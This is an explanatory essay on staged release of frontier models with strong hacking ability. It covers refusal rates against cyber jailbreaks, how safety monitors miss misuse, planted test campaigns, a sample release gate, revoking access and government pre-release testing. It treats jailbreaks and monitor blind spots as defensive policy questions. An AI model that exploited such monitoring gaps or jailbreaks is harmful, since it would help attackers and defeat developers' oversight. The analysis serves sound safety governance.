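### Astra and its restricted functions

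OpenAI separated access to GPT-6 Astra from access to the model's most dangerous functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. In tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

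Access then widened within days. On 3 September, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). By 8 September the model was generally available on Amazon Bedrock (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Five days is long enough to discover that a service crashes, but far too short for victims to report an attack and investigators to trace it to a model.

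OpenAI therefore had to justify general release with tests done before it. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected the safeguards to hinder more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, and accepted this to reduce the risk of misuse.

The company moved more slowly with advanced security work. It admitted a small group of testers first and planned to follow with Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for most defensive work. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore has a commercial as well as a public reason to widen this group.

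In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the more permissive tier. The specialist model outperforms Astra on most security tasks. The Vanguard USA reports that the new safeguards include having the model check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work. At Amazon's re:Invent conference, OpenAI extended GPT-6 Cyber to eligible Red customers on Bedrock and announced that a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, would follow soon. Evidence from one stage may not apply to a new model, so it has to be reassessed with each release.

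OpenAI has better evidence of benefit than of safety from this period. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, Poland's computer emergency team used the company's models to help find six flaws in a router system. The team confirmed that the router maker's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. Anyone can check a published fix without reading users' prompts, so developers could count such fixes at the end of each release stage.

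### Evidence from outside the prompts

Between stages, a developer with no readable records has five main sources of evidence about misuse. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Likely delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from victims and security firms | Days after extortion; months or years after espionage | Victims rarely know which model, if any, the attacker used |
| Traces of a model in seized tools | Often months, after an investigation or arrest | Attackers who delete their files or used the model only for advice |
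| Customers' incident reports | Hours to weeks after the customer notices | Thefts that nobody notices, and dishonest customers |
| Counts of safety signals | Minutes to days | Anything the monitor fails to recognise |
| Planted tests | As long as the simulated campaign, often weeks | Methods that the testers did not think of |

Seized tools can be especially informative because a malicious program that calls a model during an attack needs an API key, and an investigator who recovers the key can ask the provider which account it belongs to. If the attacker used the model only to write text, a watermark may help. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a statistical pattern that the company adds to text from models released after 2 August 2026. Police and regulators may apply to use the company's detection service. The watermark contains no information about the user, so Anthropic might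 learn that Claude had probably helped an attacker but not which key to revoke.

Counts of safety signals are available sooner but are easy to misread. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. If the developer counted blocked requests as signals, the count would fall steeply even if attackers were just as active. The developer should therefore compare counts only while the classifier stays the same, or run the old classifier silently alongside the new one for a while.

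Planted tests help the developer estimate how many cases the monitor misses. If a monitor catches 75 per cent of planted campaigns and the developer confirms six cases in real use, the best estimate is eight real cases, two of them missed. This estimate holds only if real attackers resemble the testers. When a victim or a security firm reports an attack, the developer can check that assumption by finding out whether the monitor had flagged it.

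Evidence that emerges slowly can arrive after the decision it should inform. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. At that pace, reports of espionage will often concern a model the developer has already replaced. They still matter for the successor if it has the same safeguards and customers.

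### A gate from 50 organisations to 5,000

A gate is a set of conditions that the developer writes before a stage begins and must meet before admitting more users. The sample gate below uses illustrative numbers and is for a model that can write exploits. Some of the model's customers keep the monitoring records themselves, and others use ZDR.

| Part of the gate | Sample terms |
|---|---|
| Evidence about misuse | At least 300 different planted campaigns under the new customers' privacy settings; no more than nine reach a working exploit before someone intervenes |
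| Evidence about customers | In an unannounced drill, at least 45 of the 50 organisations answer a test alert within 24 hours |
| Evidence from outside | The developer asks police, security firms and customers about known misuse and explains every report it receives |
| Evidence of benefit | Software makers have released fixes for at least half of the serious flaws that the first group reported |
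| Who decides | An executive without sales targets decides in writing; an outside reviewer reads the full results first and may postpone the decision once, by 30 days |
| Size of the step | The developer admits 450 organisations that resemble the remaining applicants, repeats the drill and a sample of the campaigns, then admits the other 4,500 |
| What stops the move | Every planted campaign of one type succeeds; a serious new jailbreak remains open; or the developer changes the model, monitor or privacy settings after the tests |
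| What triggers withdrawal | Confirmed use in an attack on an essential service; a universal jailbreak in circulation; or a monitoring failure that lasts more than 24 hours |

Waiting for real thefts could not replace the planted campaigns. If one organisation in 100 has a key stolen each year, it would take 600 years to see 300 thefts among the first 50 organisations.

Nine failures in 300 campaigns put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5 per cent. With 5,000 customers and the same rate of theft, the developer should expect 50 stolen keys a year. At that upper limit, two or three of the thieves might get a working exploit before anyone intervenes. The executive should state in writing why this is acceptable, for instance because an open model would give the thieves much the same help. For assistance with a pandemic pathogen, two or three successes a year would be intolerable,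 and 300 campaigns would be too few to show that the rate is low enough.

The rule about jailbreaks needs a definition of "serious", which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The gate could treat any jailbreak that scores high on the first two as serious, whatever its other scores, because those can rise quickly if someone publishes the method.

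Such a gate would keep 4,950 organisations waiting while attackers obtain better open models. A software company that is slow to release fixes could hold up thousands of hospitals. The condition about fixes therefore makes sense only for the function that writes exploits. If the developer has not finished its tests after 90 days, it could offer the waiting organisations a version that returns only findings and patches. They would get most of the defensive benefit, and the developer would have less reason to cut the tests short.

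### Taking access away

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes what a developer can do after releasing a model, from restricting particular users, uses or capabilities to shutting the model down. The approach borrows from how security teams handle break-ins and divides the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access, maintain a team for these corrections, and make sure customers who depend on the model know in advance that corrections may happen. Its proposals cover only models that developers serve through an interface.

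Monitoring is the weak step when the developer can't see how the model is used. A security firm might report that an attacker used Fable but be unable to name the account. The developer then can't revoke the right key and has to choose between doing nothing and restricting many innocent customers.

If the developer knows which account is involved, it can freeze the suspicious API key and require records from that customer. Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw its temporary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, including in response to misuse. New records cover only activity from that day on. Anthropic also allows certain products built on Claude to offer ZDR to their own business customers, so a withdrawal may have to pass through another company before it reaches the user.

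A stricter classifier can protect against a jailbreak without identifying anyone, but it affects every user. The one Anthropic trained for Fable's return flagged ordinary programming more often. If the developer cannot repair the classifier quickly, it can send all risky requests, or all traffic, to an older model. The developer should confirm beforehand that the older model does not have the same weakness and that there are enough machines to run it.

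A full suspension is fast but crude, as the June order showed. If Anthropic had verified its users' nationalities in advance, it could have kept the service running for those the order did not cover. But collecting nationality from every user would be intrusive, and a different order might depend on some other fact. A developer could reasonably collect such details from users of its most dangerous access tier and accept that general users may all lose service at once.

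Customers who depend on a model need an alternative in place before they receive notice that it is being withdrawn. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told users of the gateway, a service for reaching many models, that it did not know "if or when" Fable would return. Other Claude models still worked, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their customer commitments, data rules and validation procedures before switching. A hospital cannot do all of that in an evening, so it should approve a substitute in advance and run on it for a day each year.

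The developer should give notice of a planned withdrawal, but in an emergency, advance warning also gives the attacker time to finish. The developer can then cut off access first and explain within the hour which functions have stopped, which model is still available and when it will give the next update. It must also alert the makers of any software at risk, because an attacker whose key has been revoked can still use an exploit they have already saved.

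### Governments before the first customer

Giving governments pre-release access adds a stage before any company receives the model. The US executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to R&D World, the framework is voluntary, and a classified benchmark of cyber ability determines which models it covers.

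Unlike the developer, government testers may know which criminal groups are active and which flaws they exploit. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work with the testers, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Testing before release still cannot show how customers will behave. Testers could learn more by also testing the monitoring, using accounts with the same privacy settings that future customers will have.

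According to Anthropic, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the US government restricted the model three days after release. Anthropic and the US government had apparently not agreed on what kind of bypass would justify a recall. Anthropic now wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could let the government keep intelligence sources secret but require it to show the evidence to a cleared reviewer within a few days.

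A government also has its own interests, and an intelligence agency with 30 days of early access could find software flaws and keep them secret for its own operations. Foreign defenders may also depend on US government approval, since Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it coordinated wider access with the US government. An agreement on early access should therefore require testers to report any flaws they find to the software's makers, and set a fixed end date for the review.

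Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer with weak safeguards can decline it. Developers can also admit different testers for different releases. The UK's institute tested the model behind version 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security, but eWeek had reported that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance. A developer could prevent such gaps by requiring a completed outside test to pass its first gate and publishing an explanation whenever it goes ahead without one.
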